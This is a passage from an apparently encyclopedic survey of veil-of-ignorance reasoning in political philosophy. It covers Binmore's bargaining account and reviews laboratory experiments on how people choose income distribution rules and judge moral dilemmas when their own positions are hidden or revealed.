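The rule may also depend on what deliberators can do once they find out who they are. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that choice behind a veil leads to a utilitarian rule if an outside authority enforces the agreement, and to an egalitarian one if nobody does. In a comment published with the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden explains that Binmore lets each person demand to repeat the procedure if she doesn't like the position she gets.

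The three outcomes from the first section illustrate the idea, although Binmore's own argument uses a theory of bargaining. Outcome A gives Bob 1 and Andrea 9, B gives them 4 each, and C gives Bob 3 and Andrea 6. Suppose these numbers are utilities and the deliberators have an equal chance of being either person. If somebody will enforce their agreement, they choose A, because its average of 5 is the highest.

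Now suppose either person may send both of them back behind the veil. Under A, whoever turns out to be Bob has 1 and could expect 5 from another draw, so he demands one. The same thing happens after every draw, so A never takes effect. C has the same problem, because Bob has 3 and could expect 4.5 from another draw. Under B, neither person gains by drawing again. Deliberators who foresee this choose B, even though they would have preferred to bind themselves to A.

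Rawls's strains of commitment raise a similar worry. Binmore thinks Rawls could have reached an egalitarian rule without rejecting ordinary decision theory if he had taken them to their logical extreme. Instead, Rawls said that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions, while Harsanyi relied on moral commitment. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, likens both ideas to an appeal to "Mumbo-Jumbo" because he thinks neither explains why people would comply.

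Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why it needs explaining that people would keep an agreement made behind a veil. Two people get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Behind a veil, they would agree to cooperate, but when they have to act, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A court that punishes cheats would solve the problem. People who expect to deal with each other for a long time can keep an agreement without a court, because each would lose the other's future cooperation by cheating.

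Binmore accepts that a government has a reason to be utilitarian if it faithfully enforces whatever people agree on under fair conditions. But he points out that officials have interests of their own, so we can't assume that they will enforce the agreement. The choice of rule then depends partly on how far people can trust their institutions, which we can't learn from the veil itself.

Binmore's egalitarian rule takes each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement and divides it by a "social index" that reflects how much the society thinks that person should get. The rule makes the results equal and as large as possible, which doesn't necessarily make the people equal. If both indices are 1 and neither person would have anything without an agreement, the rule selects B. If Andrea's index is 2, her gain must be twice Bob's, and the rule selects C. It also selects C if both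 indices are 1 but Andrea would have had 3 without an agreement.

A higher index has the opposite effect under Binmore's utilitarian rule, which divides each person's utility by their index and adds up the results. With equal indices, the rule selects A. If we raise Andrea's index to 2, B and C tie for first.

Binmore thinks people learn these indices by imitating others in their society. He predicts that the indices will change until the egalitarian rule selects the same outcome as the Nash bargaining solution, a prediction of what rational people would agree on if they bargained face to face. It maximises the product of their gains. If Andrea and Bob start with nothing, the products are 9 in A, 16 in B and 18 in C, so they would agree on C. If Binmore is right, Andrea's index would therefore rise to twice Bob's.

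On Binmore's account, the kind of advantage that Rawls objected to in the trumpeter's case can return through the social indices, which is a problem for anyone who wants the veil to remove bargaining power. Binmore accepts this because he wants to describe how fairness works and thinks it evolved as a way to balance power. His account explains why people accept a division but does not show that they should.

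Sugden doubts the account even as a description. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, he says, the first to arrive usually goes first because everyone expects it, and nobody needs to imagine a bargain behind a veil. Binmore replies that many social norms arise this way, but fairness norms are special.

### Which facts about oneself are morally arbitrary?

The usual test for hiding a fact from deliberators is whether it is morally arbitrary, meaning that it shouldn't affect what a person gets. These writers widely agree that inborn talents are arbitrary, but they disagree about preferences, including attitudes to risk. Dworkin holds people responsible for their attitudes to risk, so he lets deliberators know their own. Ju and Moreno-Ternero follow Rawls and hide these attitudes along with talents.

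In the example at the beginning of this section, when the souls know their attitudes to risk, Bob gets 0.449 if he is cautious and 0.436 if he is bold. If he is responsible for his temperament, we may have no reason to object to the difference. If he isn't, the market gives two people with the same illness different amounts because of something neither of them chose. Averaging removes this difference, but it leaves both the cautious Bob and the bold Bob with less. So hiding an arbitrary fact doesn't necessarily help the people who would have lost out because of it.

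Moreno-Ternero and Roemer think Rawls hides too much from the parties. If people are responsible for their plans of life, as he sometimes says, the parties should know those plans. If preferences are morally arbitrary, the parties should still know how common each preference is. Rawls withholds this because he fears they would favour the most common preferences. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer reply that a party would have to treat everyone with the same preferences equally, and the more people share them, the less each can get.

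Their reply works well for money but less well for religious liberty. If 90 people have one set of preferences, ten have another, and each person has $100, taking everything from the ten would give each of the 90 only about $11 more. But a ban on a minority's religion might please each member of the majority just as much whether there are 90 of them or 90 million. Rawls therefore still has a reason to hide how common different beliefs are when the parties choose basic liberties, even if he doesn't need to hide it when they choose how to divide wealth.

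Moreno-Ternero and Roemer also accuse Rawls of rigging the choice in favor of primary goods. By hiding preferences, he leaves the parties with little else to consider. If primary goods are the right concern of justice, they argue, people with different preferences should agree on that behind the veil, and Rawls shouldn't build it into the procedure.

Binmore thinks no moral authority could settle what is arbitrary. He says his own hopes for society are accidents of his upbringing, as are everyone else's. Reformers can still try to change what their society treats as relevant, but he thinks they will fail if people find the results unfair by their existing standards.

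Even if we could agree on which facts are arbitrary, we might not be able to hide them without hiding others too. Suppose 80% of people with Bob's illness are cautious, compared with 20% of people without it, and the two groups are the same size. If we tell a soul that it is cautious, we also reveal something about its ability, because it can work out that it has an 80% chance of having the illness. If it has logarithmic utility and the contracts have equal prices, it will spend 80% of its budget on that possibility, instead of half.

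Ju and Moreno-Ternero cite a 2019 review by Lilleholt, which found that the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion varies with the kind of decision and is weaker than some earlier studies suggested. If any link remains, Dworkin can't give his souls even odds just by hiding their talents from them, because their attitudes to risk would still be evidence about those talents. He would also have to tell them to ignore that evidence, or hide their attitudes to risk too, even though he holds people responsible for those attitudes.

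## Which rule do people choose behind a veil in experiments?

In most of the derivations so far, the rule depended on how cautious an imagined deliberator was, but researchers have also put real people in similar positions. When groups of students choose a rule for dividing income, most choose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and almost none choose maximin. People who imagine a veil before judging a life-or-death dilemma become more willing to let one person die to save several others.

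### How the groups chose

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions from Rawls, that people in something like the original position should agree unanimously on a principle and that it should be the difference principle. The experiments grew to 98 sessions in the United States, Canada and Poland, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe in *Choosing Justice*.

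Each session had five students, who read a booklet about four principles for distributing income. Three were familiar: maximin, which represented Rawls's principle, the highest average, which represented Harsanyi's, and the floor-constrained average. The fourth, a range-constrained average, maximizes average income while keeping the gap between the richest and poorest within a set limit.

Anyone who chose a floor or a range limit had to say how high it should be. One sample problem offered the four distributions below. The students saw the incomes but not the averages, which are calculated as if the five income classes were the same size.

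| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Maximin selects distribution 4, and maximizing the average selects distribution 1. A floor of $14,000 leaves distributions 3 and 4, and 3 has the higher average. A range limit of $15,000 leaves distributions 2 and 4, and 2 has the higher average.

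The students had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version of the experiment, each then made four choices like this one for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 of income. After each choice, they drew a slip from a bag. The slip gave their income class and listed what they would have earned under the other principles.

The five students then had to choose a principle together. The experimenters kept another set of distributions hidden. If the group agreed on a principle, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted it and assigned the students to income classes at random. If the group didn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Students could propose their own principles, and discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. The students voted by secret ballot, and in most sessions all five had to agree.

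### What the groups chose

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 63 chose the floor-constrained average, ten chose the highest average and one chose maximin. The remaining seven chose a range limit or something else. Rawls's prediction of unanimity was much more accurate than his prediction of maximin. Among the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, only seven failed to reach one, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly told groups to vote after five minutes.

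Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa replicated the first North American sessions in Poland, which still had a communist government. The floor was the most popular choice at all four universities. The groups differed more on how high to set it. The average floor was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland, $11,272 in Florida and $19,733 in Poland.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to make the worst position more frightening. In some sessions they used practice problems with lower minimum incomes and higher maximum ones. In others they gave each student a $40 credit and explained that the group's principle would determine how much of it each person lost. They expected both changes to make maximin more attractive, but only one group in the whole series chose it. Another version of the booklet never mentioned justice, in case students were choosing the principle they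 thought the experimenters wanted.

Some students wanted a floor so that no one would starve, and others because they thought extreme poverty would increase crime. One liked knowing that "you're not going to walk away empty". Many opposed a very high floor because it would weaken the incentive to work, and opposed a range limit because it would stop people from getting rich.

Some of these reasons have little to do with the gamble the students faced. In most sessions nobody had to work for their income, so a high floor couldn't make anyone lazy. The students who worried about incentives were thinking about real economies. This makes their choice more relevant to politics, but it also means we can't treat the vote as a simple measure of how people respond to uncertainty about their own position.

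The agreement is also looser than it looks, because a floor-constrained average can be almost any rule between the average and maximin, depending on the floor. With a floor of $11,000, close to what the North American groups chose, all four distributions in the table qualify, so the rule selects distribution 1, which has the highest average. With a floor of $15,000, it selects distribution 4, as maximin does. Two groups could therefore vote for the same principle and end up at opposite ends of the table. The adjustable floor also makes the principle a convenient compromise for five people who have to agree.

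### How much caution does a floor take?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the groups supported neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. They describe Harsanyi as assuming that people are indifferent to risk. But his rule averages utilities, not incomes, so someone averse to financial risk can follow it and still reject the distribution with the highest average income.

Suppose a student has an equal chance of landing in each of the five income classes, and maximises expected utility with a constant degree of risk aversion ρ. From the table, we can calculate that she prefers distribution 1 if ρ is below about 0.6, distribution 4 if it is above about 6, and distribution 3 in between. A floor of $14,000 also selects distribution 3. We saw earlier that ρ = 1 is ordinary caution, so a follower of Harsanyi who is no more cautious than usual could be mistaken for a supporter of a floor.

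Frohlich and Oppenheimer partly expected this. They cite a 1981 model by Roger Howe and John Roemer, which implies that moderately risk-averse people will settle on an income floor and leave incomes above it unconstrained. The ten votes for the highest average income therefore show how many groups were willing to ignore income risk, but give very little evidence of how many would accept Harsanyi's rule.

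The experiments are not a fair test of Rawls either. He recommended maximin to people who care very little about gains above the minimum and who could hardly accept some of the outcomes possible under other rules. In the sample problem, the lowest class would earn $1.50 under distribution 4 and $1.20 under distribution 1. Even losing most of a $40 credit would be a minor setback. A Rawlsian can say that the students were right to reject maximin in these conditions.

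That reply protects Rawls's argument from the result, but it doesn't explain why people facing higher stakes would choose maximin instead of a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments for maximin were really arguments for insurance against disaster. We insure a house because we couldn't afford to replace it. Hare saw no reason to refuse a large gain for the better off at a small loss to the worst off once everyone has an acceptable standard of living. The students seem to have reasoned similarly.

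### People who judge alone

A unanimous vote can hide a sizeable minority. If 18% of individuals favour maximin, the chance that five people picked at random all favour it is 0.18⁵, or about one in 5,300. Discussion can change people's minds, but one group in 81 choosing maximin is still poor evidence that only about 1% of individuals wanted it.

The 18% comes from *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003), which studied 667 students at two universities in Houston. They acted as outside advisers to an imaginary society and rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. The students had nothing to gain from any of the distributions, so they were not behind a veil in the usual sense. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*,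 distinguish "veiled stakeholders", who will receive one of the shares they are choosing, from impartial spectators and ideal observers, who judge as third parties, as these students did.

Michelbach and colleagues compared each student's ratings with several patterns. The hardest part was separating maximin from a plain preference for equality, which they think a 1993 study by Gregory Mitchell and others failed to do. They therefore included a pair of distributions in which an egalitarian should prefer the more equal one, while a follower of maximin should prefer the other because it gave more to the poorest fifth.

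They could classify 76% of the students, and 18% fitted the maximin pattern. The 18% seems to be a share of those classified, which would make it about 14% of all the students. Women were more likely than men to favour equality and less likely to favour a high average, but equally likely to fit maximin.

The true share could be higher because Michelbach and colleagues tried the maximin pattern last, so anyone whose ratings also fitted another pattern had already been put in a different category. It could be lower because someone who gives the worst off very strong, but not absolute, priority would rank a short list of distributions exactly as maximin does. To tell the two apart, we would have to offer distributions in which the better off gain enormously and the worst off lose a tiny amount.

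Some students also considered the causes of income differences, which Rawls tells his parties to ignore. White students accepted more inequality when they read that effort and ability explained most differences in income, and less when they read that luck and connections did. Minority students' preferences didn't change with this information. Michelbach and colleagues suspect that minority students doubted what they read, since they also gave lower estimates of how much effort and ability explain income in the United States.

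Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2005), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, had the same people judge income distributions both for themselves and as "umpires" for others. They also varied whether people knew the chances of receiving each income.

| Chances of each income | More averse to inequality as umpires | Less averse as umpires | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | About half | About a quarter | About a quarter |
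| Unknown | About a quarter | About half | About a quarter |

When the chances were known, the most common change fits Buchak's view that we should be more careful with a stranger's prospects than we have to be with our own. When the chances were unknown, the most common change went the other way, which her view does not predict. About three quarters of the subjects changed, which makes it hard to infer a social rule directly from people's own gambles. Some of these changes could be noise, because people often answer differently when asked similar questions twice.

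Traub and colleagues also tested how well ten standards of behaviour described people's choices. Maximin described them poorly, even with ties broken in favour of the next worst off. Expected utility did well, as did a hypothesis named after the economist Kenneth Boulding, who wanted a minimum for everyone and unequal rewards above it. These two are also the most plausible explanations of what Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

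### Imagining a veil before a moral dilemma

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants for *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. They used the veil as a mental exercise and then measured its effect on people's moral judgements.

In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. The experiment had two stages:

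1. Participants in the veil group imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. They said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, and not pushing would give them a one-in-six chance.
2. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, with no veil. The control group did only this stage.

Few people normally approve of pushing. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants who had first done the exercise were more likely to approve.

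Veil reasoning had a similar effect on choices about a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation. In the donation experiment, which Karen Huang described to Marketplace (2020), participants had $200 to give to one of two charities that treat blindness, one in the United States and one in India. The veil group imagined having a one-in-three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely than the control group to choose the Indian charity, where the money would help more people.

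The veil exercise makes people calculate odds and imagine being someone else, and either could affect their judgement even if impartiality played no part. An experiment with 735 participants tested this with a dilemma in which a self-driving car can swerve into a wall, killing its one passenger, or drive on, killing nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The control group did the same exercise with a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups then judged whether it was acceptable to program cars to minimise deaths, and the veil group gave more support to saving the pedestrians.

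This is a clever control, but the reversed odds also gave people a selfish reason to save the passenger. Someone who had just chosen to save the passenger might have stuck to that answer when asked the moral question. Part of the gap could therefore come from the control group becoming less willing to save the pedestrians. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the veil also changed judgements in the footbridge case, where the control group did no exercise. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effects can't be explained by probabilistic reasoning, generic perspective-taking or anchoring, in which an earlier number or answer pulls a later one towards it.

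### Why these dilemmas cannot separate the rules

Choosing to save five people instead of one does not show that people prefer Harsanyi's rule to Rawls's, because a cautious deliberator would make the same choice as a bold one.

In the footbridge case, each of the six people either lives or dies. If we give living a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, the expected utility of each option equals the chance of living. How quickly someone's utility flattens out makes no difference, because no outcome falls between these two. The table shows how both options score under rules from earlier sections.

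| Rule | Push, and five live | Don't push, and one lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Minimum and average with equal weight | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

Every rule except maximin favours pushing. Maximin ranks the two options equally, because someone dies either way. If we break the tie by looking at the next worst-off person, maximin favours pushing too, because that person lives if we push and dies if we don't. The same reasoning applies to the self-driving car, and to the donation if we treat keeping or losing one's sight as the only two outcomes.

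The study by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues counts years of life. A hospital has one ventilator left, and a 65-year-old patient arrives moments before a 25-year-old. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Someone behind the veil has an even chance of dying at 25 or 80 if the doctor saves the older patient, and at 65 or 80 if the doctor saves the younger one. Anyone who wants a longer life should prefer the second gamble, however cautious she is. In two experiments, with 414 and 1,276 participants, the veil exercise made people more willing to give the ventilator to the younger patient, but again this result can't show whether they would accept the average or maximin.

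To tell the rules apart, we need an option that lowers the average but protects the worst off. Suppose the self-driving car could also brake, which would injure all ten people but kill nobody. If an uninjured life counts as 10, an injured life as 8.5 and a death as 0, swerving has an average of 9 and braking 8.5. Someone who cares only about the average would choose swerving, while someone who follows maximin would choose braking. Buchak's deliberator with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would also choose braking, because she values swerving at only 8.1.

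Frohlich and Oppenheimer's incomes are graded in this way, so the choices there depend on how cautious people are. *Biases in choices about fairness* reports that people who are more averse to risk also tend to be more averse to inequality, so we should expect people to differ in their choices when outcomes are graded. A student with ρ = 2 who applies the same rule to both problems would choose distribution 3 in the income problem and would want someone to push on the footbridge.

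The footbridge case is harder for a strict supporter of a floor. If the floor guarantees everyone's life, neither option meets it, and she can't use the rule to choose. She could extend the rule to leave as few people as possible below the floor, in which case she too would push.

All-or-nothing dilemmas can still reveal a concern for fair chances. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin to decide whether a lifeboat should rescue five people or one. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* found that the overwhelming majority of people surveyed would save the five. Grant, Kajii and colleagues' observer, who averages the square roots of each person's chance of living, also prefers saving the five (0.83) to tossing a coin (0.71). But she would most like a lottery that gives the one person a 1-in-26 chance of being saved and otherwise saves the five. None of Huang, Greene and Bazerman's veil exercises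 described here offered such a lottery, so they don't show how many people would want one.

### From what people choose to what is just

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics, which judge actions by their results. The findings do show that many people change their minds after considering a dilemma impartially. But in the exercise, people consider what they would selfishly want, given their odds of survival. Someone who opposes pushing a person in front of a trolley usually objects to using that person's body to stop it, and a calculation of odds leaves that objection out. The size of the shift doesn't show whether the exercise corrected a bias or drew attention away from a good reason.

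Frohlich and Oppenheimer are even more ambitious. They think philosophers have made little progress on justice because one person can't work out in an armchair what a varied group would agree on, and that experiments can do better. They admit that a popular choice doesn't count as fair just because it is popular, and name three findings that would undermine their claim:

- The students have such similar values that their agreement reflects only those values.
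- The students' backgrounds explain which principle they choose.
- The group's choice has little to do with what its members prefer.

These are good tests of whether the laboratory produced something like impartial choice. The main threat to impartiality is that the students didn't know which payment they would get but still knew their own talents, tastes and social position. One said that he planned to be making a lot of money by his fifties and wouldn't accept an average income.

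Even a perfect result on all three tests would not settle which rule people should choose. Suppose everyone in the world, with no idea of their own position, chose a floor of $11,000. This would be strong evidence against the claim that people would choose maximin under those conditions. It would also be useful evidence that people could agree on a floor and live with it, which matters to Rawls because he wants principles that people can keep. But it would not refute Rawls if he said that they cared too little about the worst off, or a utilitarian who said that they were too afraid of ending up poor.

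## Do people choose differently when they know their own position or ability?

Several researchers have kept the options the same and changed only what people know about themselves. People who learn their own position or ability mostly choose what benefits them, so their choices move towards opposite extremes. There is less evidence that they change their minds about what is fair, although older people's judgements about who should get a ventilator may be an exception.

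A chooser could know her position, her odds of reaching each position, her skill at whatever determines her position, or her attitude to risk. These kinds of knowledge affect her choice differently, and researchers can hide some of them more easily than others.

### Young and old patients

In the ventilator dilemma from the previous section, Huang and colleagues asked whether it was morally acceptable to save the 25-year-old instead of the 65-year-old who had arrived first. In their first study, 53% of the 265 people in the control group said yes, compared with 66% of the 149 who had first imagined having an even chance of being either patient.

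That sample included only 28 people over 60, so they repeated the study to compare age groups. They aimed for 1,276 participants and analysed 1,256 after excluding people who failed a comprehension question. The last column of the table shows what people in the veil group wanted for purely selfish reasons during the exercise.

| Age | Acceptable, without the exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it for themselves behind the veil |
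|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the exercise, young people were twice as likely as people over 60 to accept saving the younger patient, but after it the age groups gave almost the same answers. The 62% for the oldest group comes from only 37 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%. The observed figure falls to 55% if we include people who failed the comprehension questions, which is still well above the 33% in the control group.

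Hiding people's ages seems to have changed the choices of only the middle-aged and older groups. Young people's support for saving the younger patient hardly changed, although it should have fallen if they had been favouring their own age group.

The last column also shows that answers behind this veil still varied with age. Everyone faced the same imaginary gamble, yet 38% of the oldest group didn't want the doctor to save the younger patient, compared with 17% of the youngest. Some participants may have let their real age influence their answers.

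### Learning one's place in a group

*In search of unanimously preferred income distributions* (Cetre, Lobeck and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 320 people made a series of choices between two ways of paying a group of five. Each person chose first without knowing their rank in the group, then made most of the same choices again after learning it. In one choice, the five members would receive either 1,400, 900, 600, 300 and 100 points, or 1,000, 800, 600, 500 and 400. Both options add up to 3,300 points, worth €16.50.

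When the totals were equal, people behind the veil chose the more equal payments 63% of the time. Once they knew their ranks, everyone who would gain from the more equal payments chose them, and 80% of those who would gain from the less equal payments chose them. The other 20% gave up money to keep the group more equal. Among people whose own payment was the same either way, 70% chose the more equal payments.

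Other pairs let some people gain without anyone losing. In one, the top person could get 3,000 points instead of 1,000, while everyone else's payment stayed the same. Cetre and colleagues found that everyone behind the veil supported options like this. When people knew their ranks, support fell to about 75%, and the rest rejected gains that would have gone to someone ranked above them.

Neither Harsanyi's rule nor Rawls's can explain this change. The average favours the extra 2,000 points, and maximin either treats both options as equal or favours the extra points, depending on how we break ties. Rawls assumes that his parties don't envy one another. In this experiment, hiding people's ranks was enough to stop them from acting on envy.

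But people can also favour inequality behind a veil. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which 138 people voted on rewards in a simulated society. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favoured the top position. The researchers then assigned positions at random over five rounds. People assigned to the top were content with the original arrangement, while those at the bottom wanted more equality.

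In *Knowledge, Power, and Self-interest*, Kittel, Kanitsar and Traub (2017) also found that people acted more selfishly after learning their position. In their experiment, redistribution made incomes more equal but reduced efficiency.

### When the worst-off person has a veto

We might expect fewer people to choose maximin when they know their positions, because most of them will not be the worst off. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) describes an experiment that fits this expectation. In 1979, Curtis asked people how to divide $3 between the higher and the lower scorer on a test of motor skills. When people didn't know which scorer they were, 52% chose the division that maximin requires, compared with 13% when they knew.

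Herne and Suojanen (2004), in *The role of information in choices over income distributions*, found that groups without a veil of ignorance chose maximin more often than groups behind one.

The difference may come from how people decided. Curtis's participants each chose a division, so someone who knew she was the high scorer could favour herself. Herne and Suojanen were testing whether equal bargaining power and a veto would lead to maximin without a veil. If every member has to agree, someone who knows she will get the lowest income can refuse to accept it, whereas nobody behind a veil has that reason to refuse yet.

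The person with the highest income can also refuse, so a veto alone does not explain why the group would choose maximin. But she may find it harder to defend her position to the others. Herne and Suojanen report that arguments about justice were more common in the groups without a veil. People who know their positions have to give each other reasons, while a group behind a veil can treat the choice as a gamble and discuss the odds.

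These results should worry anyone who wants to use a veil to protect the worst off. Binmore's deliberators also reached an egalitarian outcome because anyone who disliked her position could refuse the agreement. In both cases, the worst off are protected because people can refuse after they learn who they are.

### Knowing the odds

People behind a veil may also know who has better prospects without knowing the final result. In *Fairness, Risk Aversion and the Welfare State*, Krawczyk gave 184 students in Amsterdam different chances of winning €30, ranging from 10% to 90%. He put them in groups of four, with two winners in each. Before learning who had won, each student said how much of the prize each winner should put into a pot for all four to share equally.

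If the winners shared everything, each person would get €15. A student who cared only about her own average winnings would therefore want full sharing if her chance of winning was below 50% and no sharing if it was above. In half of the rounds, 30% of the shared money disappeared, so full sharing gave each person only €10.50. In those rounds, it raised average winnings only for students whose chance of winning was below 35%.

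Most students' choices roughly matched these numbers. Students with poor chances wanted a lot of sharing, and those with good chances wanted little. When sharing became wasteful, only students with a 40% or 50% chance changed their answers, and they were the only ones whose most profitable choice had changed. This suggests the students cared little about the waste itself.

Krawczyk also varied the chances of the other group members. For example, a student with a 60% chance might be in a group whose members had chances of 40%, 40%, 60% and 60%, or in one with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Her own prospects were the same in both, so a preference for more sharing in the second group would show concern about unequal opportunity. Krawczyk found no such preference. Students took longer to decide in the more unequal groups, so they probably noticed the difference.

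Preuss and Reyes also found that people respond weakly to unequal opportunity. They asked a representative American sample to redistribute money between other workers. People redistributed less when luck had multiplied the rewards for effort than when luck had decided incomes directly.

Some of Krawczyk's students gave up money for equality, but he had to separate this from confusion and caution. A student with a very low chance of winning should want full sharing when sharing loses none of the money. In the sessions decided by luck, 17 of 23 such students chose it every time, and he attributes the other choices to confusion. Students with an 80% or 90% chance of winning went against their own interest more often than those with a very low chance, which he takes as evidence that they disliked inequality.

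He argues that caution can't explain the difference, because a student with an 80% chance would need a risk aversion ρ of about 0.7 to want any sharing, and one with a 90% chance would need a ρ above 1.1. A ρ of 0.7 wouldn't be unusual if lifetime income were at stake, but it is high for €30. The better evidence against caution is that the difference was significant only when luck decided the winners, since caution should matter just as much when skill decides them.

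*In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* reports another laboratory experiment in which people's preferences for redistribution became more extreme as they became less uncertain about their income. Most people seemed to treat redistribution as insurance against bad luck. A smaller group proposed amounts that didn't serve their own interests, but most of them had little to lose by doing so.

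All of these people knew at least roughly what their chances were, but Rawls also wanted to hide the odds. *Preferences for equity in health behind a veil of ignorance* reports an experiment in which people imagined a veil and chose how to distribute years of life between two groups. Those who were told the probabilities and those who weren't preferred balanced distributions to a similar extent. Traub and colleagues, in contrast, found that withholding the odds changed how people judged incomes for others, so the effect may depend on what is at stake or how the question is asked.

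### Knowing one's skill, or thinking one does

In half of Krawczyk's sessions, a quiz on general knowledge and reasoning decided who won. Students with a low chance of winning generally had to score higher, so the overall odds were the same as in the sessions decided by luck. *A glimpse through the veil of ignorance* (2010), the journal article on this experiment, reports that students chose to share about 20% less when the quiz decided the winners. The evidence for a difference is moderate. In Krawczyk's companion paper, one standard test gives a 2.8% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance, and another gives 6.5%.

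Krawczyk thinks students wanted to share less because they considered winnings from the quiz more legitimate. Overconfidence does not seem to be the reason, since their estimates of their own chances were close to the odds he had given them.

In *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013) made students guess their own position. They ran 16 sessions of 21 students each at Brown University. Pre-tax earnings ranged from $0.11 to $100, in proportion to incomes in the United States. Who earned what would depend on a random draw, the average income of each student's home area, a quiz or a game of Tetris. Every student chose a tax rate for each method, with the revenue shared equally.

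The students made these choices in up to three situations:

1. They chose for the other 20 people and had no stake in the tax.
2. They chose knowing that the tax would apply to them too, but not what they would earn.
3. In seven of the sessions, they learned their rank under each method and could choose again.

In the second situation, their guesses about themselves made a large difference. Those who expected to finish first or second in the quiz, in Tetris or by family background chose an average tax of 3%, while those who expected to be in the bottom three chose 76%. Among confident students, the averages were 2% and 82%. People who don't know their rank but can guess it can therefore be divided in much the same way as people with no veil.

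About half of these guesses were too optimistic, 30% were too pessimistic and 20% were right. On average, students expected to finish one and a half places higher than they did.

A small error like this can have a large effect when a few people earn far more than everyone else. Suppose three people earn 10, 20 and 60, and taxing all income and sharing it equally would give each of them 30. The middle earner would gain 10. But if she thinks she is equally likely to earn 20 or 60, she expects 40 on average and may vote against the tax. Once she learns that she earns 20, she has a reason to vote for it.

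Durante and colleagues found the same pattern. In the sessions where students learned their ranks, the average tax rose by about 13.5 percentage points for the three methods that depended on skill or background. This is surprising if redistribution is only insurance, because people who know their income no longer need insurance. When they allowed for the difference between expected and actual rank, the increase shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. So overconfidence, more than the loss of uncertainty, seems to explain why the students chose lower taxes earlier.

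Harsanyi's observer can't overestimate its own position, because it assumes an equal chance of being each person. Experimenters who want real people to reason like the observer have to give them those odds explicitly. If people are only kept from seeing their results, they may assume they did better than they really did.

### Choosing whom to share with

People who know they are productive may also avoid sharing by joining others like themselves. Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2019), in *The role of ignorance in the emergence of redistribution*, let people choose among distribution rules, each applying only to those who chose it. A rule that shared a lot of income was therefore more valuable if productive people chose it too. People redistributed more when they were uncertain about their own productivity than when they had full information.

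*Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, found that redistribution depended less on the degree of uncertainty than expected. *When more uncertainty leads to insufficient redistribution* (Gerber, 2013) reports that people redistributed less than the theory predicted under full uncertainty and more than it predicted under partial uncertainty. Some people chose to redistribute and others chose not to, however much they knew about their own productivity, so hiding it did not produce agreement on a single rule.

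In some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, students agreed on a principle as a group and then worked for pay under it, which showed them how productive they were. Support for the income floor continued. These students had already committed themselves to the floor, so this is better evidence that people can accept one than that productive people would choose one from the start.

### Separating caution from concern for others

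Researchers can hide participants' rank from them but not their attitude to risk, so participants are like Dworkin's souls, who know how they feel about risk. Researchers can still measure that attitude and test whether it explains what participants choose behind the veil.

Hörisch, who published the final version of her paper as Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), did this with 167 students in Mannheim. Each student decided how to divide 12 units of money between a "dictator" and a "receiver". Every unit given to the receiver lost half its value, so keeping everything gave payments of 12 and 0, and equal payments of 4 each required giving away 8 units. All the students made this choice in a version that involved only themselves, and each also played one of the two versions with another person:

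- The student knew that she was the dictator, and another student was the receiver.
- The student had an even chance of being either, and another student took the other role.
- The student had an even chance of being either, but nobody took the other role, so her choice affected only her.

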